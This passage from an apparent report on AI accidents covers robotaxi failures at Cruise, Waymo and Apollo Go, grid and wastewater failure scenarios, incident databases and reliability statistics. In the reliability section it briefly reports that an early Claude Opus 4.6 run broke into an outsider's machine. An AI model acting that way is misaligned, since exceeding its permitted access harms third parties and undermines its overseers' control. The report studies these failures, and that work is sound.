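**Power.** Grid operators use AI mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Older automation does much of the second-by-second balancing, sending generators new output targets according to fixed rules. AI's role may be growing. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that early adopters are moving AI "into the control loop" and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for such plants, and does not say how many sites are involved.

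**Water.** CISA lists dams and wastewater plants among the places where a control failure can injure people, but gives no example of AI running either. The AI uses it describes for industrial plants in general, such as spotting faulty equipment, would mostly be advisory in waterworks too.

In hospitals, AI that reads scans or warns of sepsis advises a clinician. Some insulin pumps adjust doses by themselves, but they have mostly used fixed formulas, not trained models.

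**Transport.** The best records of what happens when AI controls equipment in a public service come from cars, because driverless taxis fully control their steering and brakes on public roads and operate in many cities. By August 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, covered 28 cities worldwide, FintecDaily (2026) reports, citing Baidu's accounts.

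### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, throwing them into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, ran over them and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

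Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was a misjudgment in the sense used here. The car lost track of the pedestrian just before impact and then classified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane but did not detect this because of an error in its map. It finally stopped because a wheel was slipping against the trapped pedestrian, and the car treated the slipping as a fault in its own movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

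Human supervision could not have prevented the dragging. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it had not needed anyone's approval to move and was already moving.

Exponent's analysis contradicts Cruise's statement that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the car's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented any contact, although few human drivers could have reacted that fast. The car instead sped up slightly. Koopman also points to an earlier chance to avoid the collision. The car had tracked the pedestrian stopping in front of the Nissan, and its predictions were consistent with the two colliding, but it did not account for that possibility. A cautious driver might have slowed down at that point.

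By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the dragging but did not mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission. Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise, found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Cruise stopped driving nationwide and recalled its software, and Koopman reports that it later cut 24% of its workforce.

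Whether it is safe for a driverless car to stop or pull over depends on what is under and around it. Pulling over is meant to put the car in a safe state, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the standard behind the term only requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 pm, these requests rose far above their usual volume,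 and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer.

If cars send requests even slightly faster than remote workers can answer them, long waits build up. Suppose the workers can answer ten requests a minute and cars normally send four, so waits are short. If a blackout raises the number to 12, the queue grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait six minutes. The waiting cars block the streets even though each is behaving as its designers intended.

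According to figures Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops, not cars. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, which fits Waymo's percentage.

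The effects on emergency services appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for the city's fire, police and emergency departments as well:

- A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.
- At the substation fire itself, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to let other units through.
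- Stalled cars blocked seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed its answers on the hotline. This was a common-cause failure, because the same surge stranded the cars and delayed the dispatchers who were trying to get them moved.

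Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 pm, almost an hour after the surge began. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, so ending the rides did not quickly clear the roads.

Waymo and the city disagree about how serious this was. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, while the city recorded at least four. SFMTA admits that it can't always separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the blackout in its records, but expects that busy staff left many cases out. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's current rule-making. That is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay, even though neither side says whether the patient came to harm. At the hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it had for each remote worker, which a city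 would need to know to plan for a larger blackout.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also means that humans check fewer of the cars' decisions. The change is probably right for dark traffic lights, which the cars usually handled well.

### Later failures across whole fleets

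Four more events in 2026 affected many cars or had one cause that could have done so.

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Wuhan, China | At least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped, many in the middle of the road |
| June | United States | A recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo cars, after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites |
| 4 July | San Francisco | Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic |
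| 18 November | San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo paused its service in heavy rain, after one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down |

*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes the recall. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes the holiday breakdowns, during which one car also drove over a lit firework and caught fire. The recall differs from the other three events in that only some cars had entered construction sites, but the rest of the fleet carried the same risk.

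The Wuhan stoppage is the most similar to the San Francisco one. Police received the first reports at 8.57 pm, according to Caixin Global (2026), and Reuters (2026) attributes the number of cars to a traffic officer. The police reported no injuries and suspected a "system failure". Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that some passengers were stranded for hours and that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

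According to a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), the cars stopped where they were as a precaution because they had lost their connection to Baidu's remote servers. That is plausible, since customer service told one passenger about a network fault, but it is not an official finding. FintecDaily reports that Baidu had not published the cause by early September, although its cars had returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China resumed authorising robotaxis in July after a suspension of several months. A draft national standard would require a car to cope by itself when its connection or remote help fails.

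If Ifeng is right, both cities had the same weakness, because every car relied on one remote service and stopped when that service was unavailable. Stopping is usually safe for one car on a quiet street, but not for 100 cars on main roads at night.

Waymo's response to the November flooding suggests some progress. The company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. But a substation fire comes without warning, so an operator can't reduce its fleet beforehand as it can in the days before a storm.

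### From a wrong forecast to a blackout

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. Operators forecast the next day's demand, schedule power stations to meet it and keep some in reserve. Suppose an AI system forecasts a peak of 40,000 megawatts, and the operator schedules that much plus a reserve of 2,000. Demand then reaches 43,000. If the operator cannot buy more power or start another station, it is 1,000 megawatts short and has to disconnect about 2.3% of demand, usually by cutting off one district after another for an hour or so.

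Customers would be angry, but the outage would be controlled and the rest of the grid would keep working. The error would grow into a general blackout only if other things went wrong too.

| Step | In real grids | With AI as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning underestimates demand, and the grid runs short | California, August 2020: too little demand in the day-ahead schedules contributed to rolling outages | Plausible, since AI already makes forecasts |
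| 2. A heavily loaded line disconnects, because a protective device mistakes the load for a short circuit | Ohio, August 2003 | Conjecture |
| 3. The control room does not realise how bad things are | Ohio, August 2003: the alarm software had failed without the operators knowing | Conjecture, though people do miss AI errors |
| 4. Many generators react to the disturbance in the same way and cut their output | South Australia, September 2016: a setting in several wind farms, unknown to the grid operator, made them reduce power after repeated voltage dips | Conjecture, but many battery sites could share one model |
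| 5. The remaining lines and power stations overload and disconnect | Both 2003 and 2016: about 50 million people in the US and Canada lost power, and so did almost all of South Australia | Would follow from the earlier steps, whatever caused them |

Official investigators did not blame an AI system in any of these three cases. The precedents show that grids can fail in each of these ways, and that a wrong setting in ordinary software can cause such a failure. But the steps come from three different grids, so the precedents don't establish that the whole chain is likely, and a story that combines the worst moments of each tends to seem more probable than it is. If each of the five steps had a one-in-five chance of following the one before, the chance of the whole chain would be one in 3,125. The true figure could be much higher, because strain on a grid makes several of the steps more likely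 at once.

In step 1 the AI system only advises, and operators have hours to compare the forecast with actual demand, but in step 4 it commands equipment, and the batteries would react within seconds. Grid operators worried about this scenario should therefore pay more attention to what many small automatic controllers would do together than to the forecast.

### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (12 February 2026), the research and advisory company Gartner predicts such a shutdown by 2028. The announcement quotes the analyst Wam Voster, who expects the next great failure to come from something like "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". Gartner gives the example of a model that misclassifies demand on the grid as instability and unnecessarily cuts off power to whole regions.

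The mistake is realistic, because the protective device in Ohio made a similar one in 2003 by following a fixed rule. But an AI system could cut off a region only if it controlled the switches, or if operators followed its advice almost immediately. Gartner says that modern grids rely on AI for real-time balancing, but does not name a grid where AI controls the switches.

The announcement gives no probability or method for the prediction, and refers clients to a fuller report. Gartner also sells advice to the security managers it is addressing. The prediction is best read as one analyst's warning. Its accompanying advice, such as testing changes on a simulated copy of the system first, would be sound even if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

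It is also hard to say what would prove the forecast wrong. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year, and the announcement doesn't specify how much infrastructure has to shut down, or for how long. Its definition of these systems includes robots and drones, and China belongs to the G20, so on a loose reading the Wuhan stoppage might count if the cause turned out to be a misconfiguration, though most people would not call a taxi fleet national critical infrastructure.

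A fair test would require that an essential service fails across a country or a large region for several hours, that an official investigation names the configuration of an AI system as a main cause, and that the same mistake in ordinary software would probably not have had the same result. The last condition is necessary because ordinary software can already cause widespread disruption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries.

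By that test, the forecast will probably fail. AI is still mostly used for advice in power and water, and two or three years is a short time for utilities to hand over control of a national system. A regional failure seems more likely, particularly if battery and solar farms adopt agents as quickly as Lee suggests. If 2028 ends without a confirmed case, that will be evidence against Gartner's forecast, but not conclusive evidence. Lee also warns that too many industrial operators collect too little data from their equipment to work out why something failed, so an AI system could cause an outage without anyone being able to prove it.

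## Damage to the environment

Very few recorded AI incidents involve direct damage to the environment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to score incidents in the AI Incident Database for ten kinds of harm, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5. Only one incident has scored above 1 for direct environmental damage. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, but the count of one is undated and may come from an older, smaller set.

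The initiative doesn't name the incident. One candidate is the use of gas turbines to power data centres for xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1144*, which is classed as environmental harm, describes allegations that xAI ran 33 turbines in South Memphis with a permit for 15. However, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) adopted its five-point scale in June 2025, when its data ended at incident 1116. If the count of one dates from then, incident 1144 came too late to be included.

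Even if the turbines are the one incident, they were not an accident, since the database classifies the cause as human and intentional. Two later entries were not accidents either. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1677* concerns 57 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators maintain that temporary turbines needed no air permit. The OECD's *SpaceXAI Data Centers Cause Environmental Harm Through Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2026) reports a commitment to remove 69 turbines from the two areas by July 2027. Such pollution, like the ordinary energy and water use of data centres, comes from running AI as intended, not from a mistake by an AI system or its operators.

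### Few accidents or few records?

The count of environmental incidents depends on whether reviewers score severity as 1 or 2, and they often disagree. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently scored the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks of an earlier version of the tracker that about a fifth of incidents had a severity score that differed from a human's by one or two points. A few such differences could raise the count from one to several, or reduce it to zero.

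Accidents that damage the environment can also be recorded under other headings. When three robots collided at a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado and started a major fire, the AI Incident Database classed the event as a lack of capability or robustness. That describes the cause reasonably well, but anyone searching for environmental harm would miss it. The only examples in the definition of environmental harm on the database's *MIT* page are the energy that data centres use and the materials and carbon footprint of AI hardware.

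The OECD's monitor includes incidents that AI errors did not clearly cause. OECD's *AI-powered satellite analysis detects Hvar oil spill* (2025) counts as an AI incident a spill that the AI system only detected. OECD's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crash Causes Oregon Field Fire* (2022) is more relevant, because a self-flying test drone crashed and its burning battery set fire to several acres of wheat. But the crash followed a motor failure, and nothing in the entry suggests that the drone's software made a mistake.

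Some cases have probably gone unrecorded. The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary submissions, and an inspector who finds dead fish downstream of a factory will look for a broken pump or an open valve, not for the model that chose a setting. But large spills attract regulators and reporters, so the databases probably haven't missed many that were caused by AI. They more likely contain few such spills because AI systems still rarely control equipment that could cause serious pollution.

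### How an AI error could cause pollution

An AI controller can damage the environment most directly through a wrong setting, even if the equipment follows its commands exactly. In a typical wastewater plant, bacteria break down the sewage in tanks, and blowers supply the oxygen they need. With too little air, ammonia passes through the plant untreated. Too little disinfectant leaves harmful germs in the water, while too much can poison fish. In a chemical plant, a temperature set too high can raise the pressure until a relief valve opens and vents gas.

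AI systems already control some industrial processes. In early 2022, an AI system from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa controlled the valves of a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant adopted it for regular use the following year. Suppliers also sell trained models that set aeration targets in wastewater plants, mainly to save electricity. Each of these systems is built for one process and controls far less than a language model with access to a whole plant could.

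AI systems can also add to environmental damage by missing a leak or fire, which then continues for longer. How much longer depends on whether anyone else is watching. OECD's *AI Systems Enable Early Wildfire Detection and Response in Western US* (2026) describes cameras in Arizona and Colorado that detect smoke for utilities and fire agencies. If a camera misses a fire, a passer-by can still report it. The risk is greater in Hanam, South Korea, where drones replaced the traditional patrols, according to OECD's *AI-Enabled Drones Prevent Wildfires in Hanam City, South Korea* (2026). The entry credits the drones with a spring season without wildfires, but this is weak evidence that they work, since there were no fires for them to detect.

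Leaks are harder to catch than fires if nobody is responsible for the place where they start. *Leaks and Spills*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), explains that most chemical spills happen at the transition between stages of handling, such as transport and storage. An AI agent that schedules deliveries might rely on yesterday's record of a tank's level and send a lorry to fill a tank that is already full. The storage site's own system might then be the only safeguard against a spill.

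Navigation errors are a third way AI systems could damage the environment. A ship that miscalculates its position can run aground and spill fuel oil even if it has no cargo, and a lorry carrying solvent can pollute a stream if it leaves the road. Driverless taxis have already made errors that would be serious in such a lorry, including driving past ramp closures into construction sites. Most hazardous cargo still travels with a human driver or crew, so this is a risk to consider before that changes.

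### Six hours or fifteen minutes

Suppose a wastewater plant discharges 1,000 cubic metres an hour into a river, and an AI system controls the blowers. One night the oxygen sensor in the tank drifts and reads too high, so the AI system cuts the air to save electricity, while the operator's screen still shows an ideal oxygen level. The bacteria slow down, and the water leaving the plant contains 25 grams of ammonia per cubic metre instead of the usual 2.

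A plant that discharges 1,000 cubic metres an hour releases 6,000 cubic metres of badly treated water if a technician finds the error after six hours, but 250 cubic metres if a separate ammonia sensor at the outlet stops the discharge after 15 minutes. In this simplified example, the ammonia rises at once and the river contained none before.

| | Error lasts six hours | Sensor stops it after 15 minutes |
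|---|---|---|
| Badly treated water | 6,000 cubic metres | 250 cubic metres |
| Ammonia released | 150 kg | About 6 kg |
| Level in a small stream (1,000 cubic metres an hour) | 12.5 g per cubic metre | The same, but for 15 minutes |
| Level in a larger river (36,000 cubic metres an hour) | About 0.7 g per cubic metre | The same, but for 15 minutes |

The second sensor cuts the volume by a factor of 24 but does not change the peak concentration. A sustained concentration of 12.5 grams per cubic metre could kill fish in the small stream, particularly in warm, alkaline water. The same release would probably do much less harm in the larger river.

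Stopping the discharge is also difficult because the town's sewage keeps arriving at 1,000 cubic metres an hour. A spare 2,000-cubic-metre tank can hold two hours of sewage while operators restore treatment. Without one, they can only increase the air supply and wait for the bacteria to recover, and the plant will release more than 250 cubic metres in the meantime.

The outlet sensor helps because it measures something different in a different place, whereas a second oxygen sensor in the same tank might drift in the same way as the first. Having no second source of information is worse. Two Amazon delivery drones crashed during test flights in Oregon after Amazon had removed their backup sensors. According to OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), rain made the drones' laser sensors falsely register contact with the ground, and the software shut off the propellers in mid-air.

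The volume of a release is a poor measure of its damage unless the water's contents are known. Bacteria in a healthy river can convert ammonia within days or weeks, but mercury doesn't break down and can build up in sediment and fish long after the water is clean. A few cubic metres of mercury solution may therefore do more damage than the whole six-hour release. Location also matters, because a release just above a drinking-water intake or a shellfish bed can harm people who never go near the plant. The EU's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, on when companies must report AI incidents, takes account of the environment's earlier condition and of how long, how widespread and how reversible the damage is.

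### The West Point flood

An accident at Seattle's West Point sewage plant shows how faulty instruments and difficult decisions can cause a much bigger release. There is no sign that AI was involved. The plant was running at full capacity during a storm on 9 February 2017. Kelly (2017), in *West Point Flood Investigation Findings Report*, and King County's *Independent Assessment of the West Point Treatment Plant* (2017) give this sequence:

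| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.12 am | Power fails to two of the four pumps that push treated water out to sea, and to the hydraulic controls for all four pumps' valves |
| 2.14 am | The other two pumps stop as well |
| 2.15 am | A float switch detects high water at the pumps, and gates close to stop more water reaching them |
| 2.25 am | The first treatment tanks, which now have no way to empty, overflow into the tunnels below |
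| 3.03–3.04 am | Operators stop the incoming pumps by hand, and a bypass sends the flow untreated into Puget Sound |
| 3.05 am | The flooding stops |

The tanks had float switches, set a foot below the rim, that should have stopped the incoming pumps automatically. The switches had battery power and worked independently of the plant's main control system, but all eight of their circuits failed. The rods that held the floats had bent, and the floats apparently stuck in their pipes. This was a common-cause failure, so having several copies of the same switch did not help.

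The operators also had far too many alarms. Kelly counts 2,155 in about an hour, and King County 2,315 in 51 minutes, or roughly 45 a minute. The control system didn't rank them, and none indicated that the plant was flooding. The operators had taken manual control of the incoming pumps by 2.14 am but kept them running for another 49 minutes. They were trying to restart the outgoing pumps and delay a bypass as long as possible, because a bypass meant sending untreated water into the Sound.

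That decision was understandable, but the delay did a lot of damage. Working float switches would have prevented the flood, which wrecked electrical and mechanical equipment under the tanks. They probably would not have prevented the bypass, because the outgoing pumps had stopped and the storm water still had to be discharged. The King County Auditor's Office (2019) puts the discharge of untreated or partly treated sewage at 244 million gallons, about 920,000 cubic metres. Over the next 77 days, while the plant was recovering, nearly 8 billion gallons more, over 30 times that amount, received only limited treatment.

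Other totals are lower. Kelly's preliminary figure was over 180 million gallons, mostly stormwater. *A disaster years in the making* (Willmsen and Mapes, 2017) gives 235 million gallons over three days in February, including 30 million of raw sewage. The totals differ partly because they cover different periods.

Investigators also differed over how well the staff had performed. King County's assessment concluded that the operators did everything that could reasonably be expected, given that their training had not prepared them for this kind of emergency. The Washington Department of Ecology's *West Point treatment plant fined and required to make significant investments* (2017) listed "poor operation", inadequate maintenance and too little backup equipment among the causes, and announced a fine of $361,000. The two views are compatible if "poor operation" refers to how the county ran the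 plant over the years rather than to what the night shift did.

Despite the volume released, the Seattle Times reported a year later that the water quality of Puget Sound was barely affected. This was probably because much of the release was stormwater and the Sound is large, deep and tidal. Pollutants that build up in animals take longer to assess. The county sampled sediment, clams, crabs and fish over three years and published its last report on the effects in 2022, according to King County's *Public engagement* page.

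AI could have helped most with the alarms. By 2.15 am, the plant's data showed that water was still entering the tanks and that the gates had blocked the outflow. A system that put this at the top of the screen would have given the operators ten minutes to act before the first overflow. A short conventional program that compared inflow with outflow could have done the same without AI.

Better software could not have supplied backup power to the valves or straightened the rods. It might not have predicted the float failure either. A float switch sends no signal while the water is low, whether it works or not, so someone has to test it. The water company's agent had a similar problem when it took a storm station's silence to mean the station had closed.

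An AI system controlling the pumps might have saved most of the 38 minutes between the first overflow and the shutdown, but only if it could measure the tank level without relying on the stuck floats. It would also have needed the right goal, because an AI system told to avoid untreated discharges might have kept pumping for the same reason the operators did, and flooded the plant. King County's assessment called for guidelines on when operators should open the bypass, and for more passive systems that relieve the plant when automation or power fails. For example, an overflow channel just below the rim of a tank would work by gravity, regardless of the sensor readings.

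## How often accidents happen and how reliability is measured

The AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker record harmful events, so they are useful for learning what can go wrong with AI. They cannot show how often it goes wrong because they do not record how many times people used AI without trouble.

### What the databases count

| Collection | Where its events come from | Who classifies them | Size |
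|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit news and official reports, and editors review them | Editors, with extra labels from outside researchers for some entries | Incident numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software gathers news articles and groups them into events | Mostly AI | Thousands of entries |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | A language model | 1,600 incidents |

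The MIT tracker only relabels entries from the AI Incident Database, so when both show a rise in some kind of harm, that is only one piece of evidence.

The collections also define incidents differently. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. It therefore doesn't require proof, and it counts a near miss as an incident, whereas the OECD would call it a hazard. One early entry is about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

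A single entry can also cover many events. The database has one entry for a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse families of fraud, although each family's case could have been its own incident. Paeth and colleagues also mention chatbots with millions of users, where even a small error rate can affect thousands of people similarly, too many for anyone to write a separate entry for each.

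News coverage strongly influences which incidents get into the AI Incident Database. In September 2026, its front page showed five recent entries. Four concerned people accused or convicted of using AI tools to track partners, make sexual images of a neighbour or plan a knife attack. Only the fifth was an accident, in which an AI note-taker reportedly added illegal drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. One of the four criminal cases had been in the local news in 2022, so a rise in entries in a given year doesn't necessarily mean that more incidents happened that year.

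Selective reporting can also distort trends in severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that incidents of toxic and malicious content have become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" cases each year. The harm may have grown, or reporters may have stopped covering minor cases, such as rude chatbots.

The lack of data on how often AI systems are used is the hardest problem to fix. Suppose the databases record 20 accidents with coding agents in one year and 60 in the next. If people gave agents 10 million tasks in the first year and 100 million in the second, the recorded rate fell from 2 to 0.6 per million tasks even though the number of recorded accidents tripled. AI companies know roughly how many tasks their agents carry out, but outsiders generally don't.

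### Six ways that AI causes harm

Incident records are better evidence of how harm happens. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) identified six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
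|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Someone builds a system to do harm | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system, against its developer's intentions | Criminals writing malicious software with ChatGPT |
| Attack | Someone attacks the AI system itself | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | An algorithm in Arkansas that miscalculated care hours for over 19% of a programme's beneficiaries |
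| Failure of human oversight | The people checking the system accept its errors | Reviewers who confirmed false accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage because of where people use it | A gunfire detector in Chicago that kept police so busy that they answered emergency calls more slowly |

The last three are accidents. The cheating case involved an English test for immigrants to the UK. Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, a rate so high that anyone should have realized the software was broken. Two staff members had to agree before a result was invalidated, yet more than half of the tests were invalidated, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. Each decision may have looked reasonable by itself, but apparently nobody looked at the total.

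AI failure was the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. Allowing for chance in the sampling, its share of the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%. This range doesn't apply to AI accidents in general, because the database is biased towards newsworthy cases and a larger sample from it would have the same bias. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm in particular is underrepresented because it is less spectacular.

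Deliberate harm now makes up a larger share of the database than it once did. Hoffmann found 48 incidents of intended harm in which it was unclear whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, so at least 24% of the sample involved intended harm. In Williams and Yampolskiy's 2021 count, the share was about 9%. The two studies used different definitions, but the difference is large, and Hoffmann's method probably understates the difference because Hoffmann counted incidents as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent.

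Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm depends only weakly on how capable a model is, since many of the cases involve simple, single-purpose systems. The cases show that simple systems can do serious harm. But Hoffmann's conclusion is about rates, and simple systems have been in use longer and in more places. The database doesn't include the number of uses, so it can't show whether a more capable system is more or less likely to cause an accident each time someone uses it.

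### What a clean record proves

A company that wants a failure rate has to count its own trials. If a system has not failed in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of p that makes this 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

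For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

By this rule, the forty harmless batches that reassured the water company's supervisor only rule out a failure rate above about 7%, or one batch in 14. Much longer records can also be less reassuring than they sound if people use the system a lot:

| Clean runs in testing | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at one million runs a day |
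|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 10,000 clean runs, the rule gives 300 failures a day as an upper limit, not a prediction. The true number could be zero, and the test results are consistent with either figure. A single failure in the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs.

The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, that one result doesn't affect another, and that somebody notices each failure. Tests of AI agents can break all of these assumptions. If testers run 100 tasks 100 times each, a model that misunderstands a task may fail it every time, so the 10,000 runs may provide little more information about new tasks than 100 runs would. The limit is then closer to 3% than to 0.03%. Failures can also go unnoticed. The early Claude Opus 4.6 run that broke into an outsider's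 machine in January 2026 would have been counted as free of failures until August.

The most common difficulty in measuring reliability is that test conditions differ from those in actual use. Ten thousand clean-ups of a test database with no storm stations would not show how the water company's agent treats such stations. A new model version, a new tool or wider access can also change the failure rate, which makes earlier runs weaker evidence of the current rate. Because companies update their agents every few months, few can collect the millions of comparable runs needed to measure how often a rare and serious failure occurs.

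### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driving is the best test of these ideas because researchers know roughly how many miles driverless cars have driven and how often people crash. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

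Fleets have since grown much larger. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports that Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026. At that pace, they would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months.

The most thorough independent comparison of driverless and human driving is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. It compares about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo between 2021 and 2024 with all human driving in the same urban areas and years, about 222 billion miles. It excludes motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

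| Per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Fatal crashes | 0 | 0.02 | Too few miles to tell |

The hardest part was deciding what counts as a crash, because companies had to report even slight contact to the federal regulator, while people report only about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read every report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in total, or 7.4 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate. Only 25 of them, or 0.5 per million miles, would clearly have been reported to the police. The published rate of 1.28 cautiously includes another 39 doubtful cases.

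Allowing for chance, the overall reduction is plausibly between 60% and 75%, well above zero. The evidence for smaller groups is much weaker. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where it had very few crashes. The study found only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers.

Injuries were lower partly because almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Including them is right for deciding whether robotaxis make the roads safer than they are now, but Waymo's advantage would be smaller against careful, sober drivers.

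Waymo's own figures from September 2026 cover a longer distance. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than the human benchmark would predict. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes where the benchmark predicted about 1,026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a larger reduction, 95%, for serious crashes. Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result, but Teoh and colleagues found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, using a different method, although they relied on Waymo for the number of miles.

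None of this shows whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's category of serious crashes can't be used to compare deaths either, because it combines them with serious injuries.

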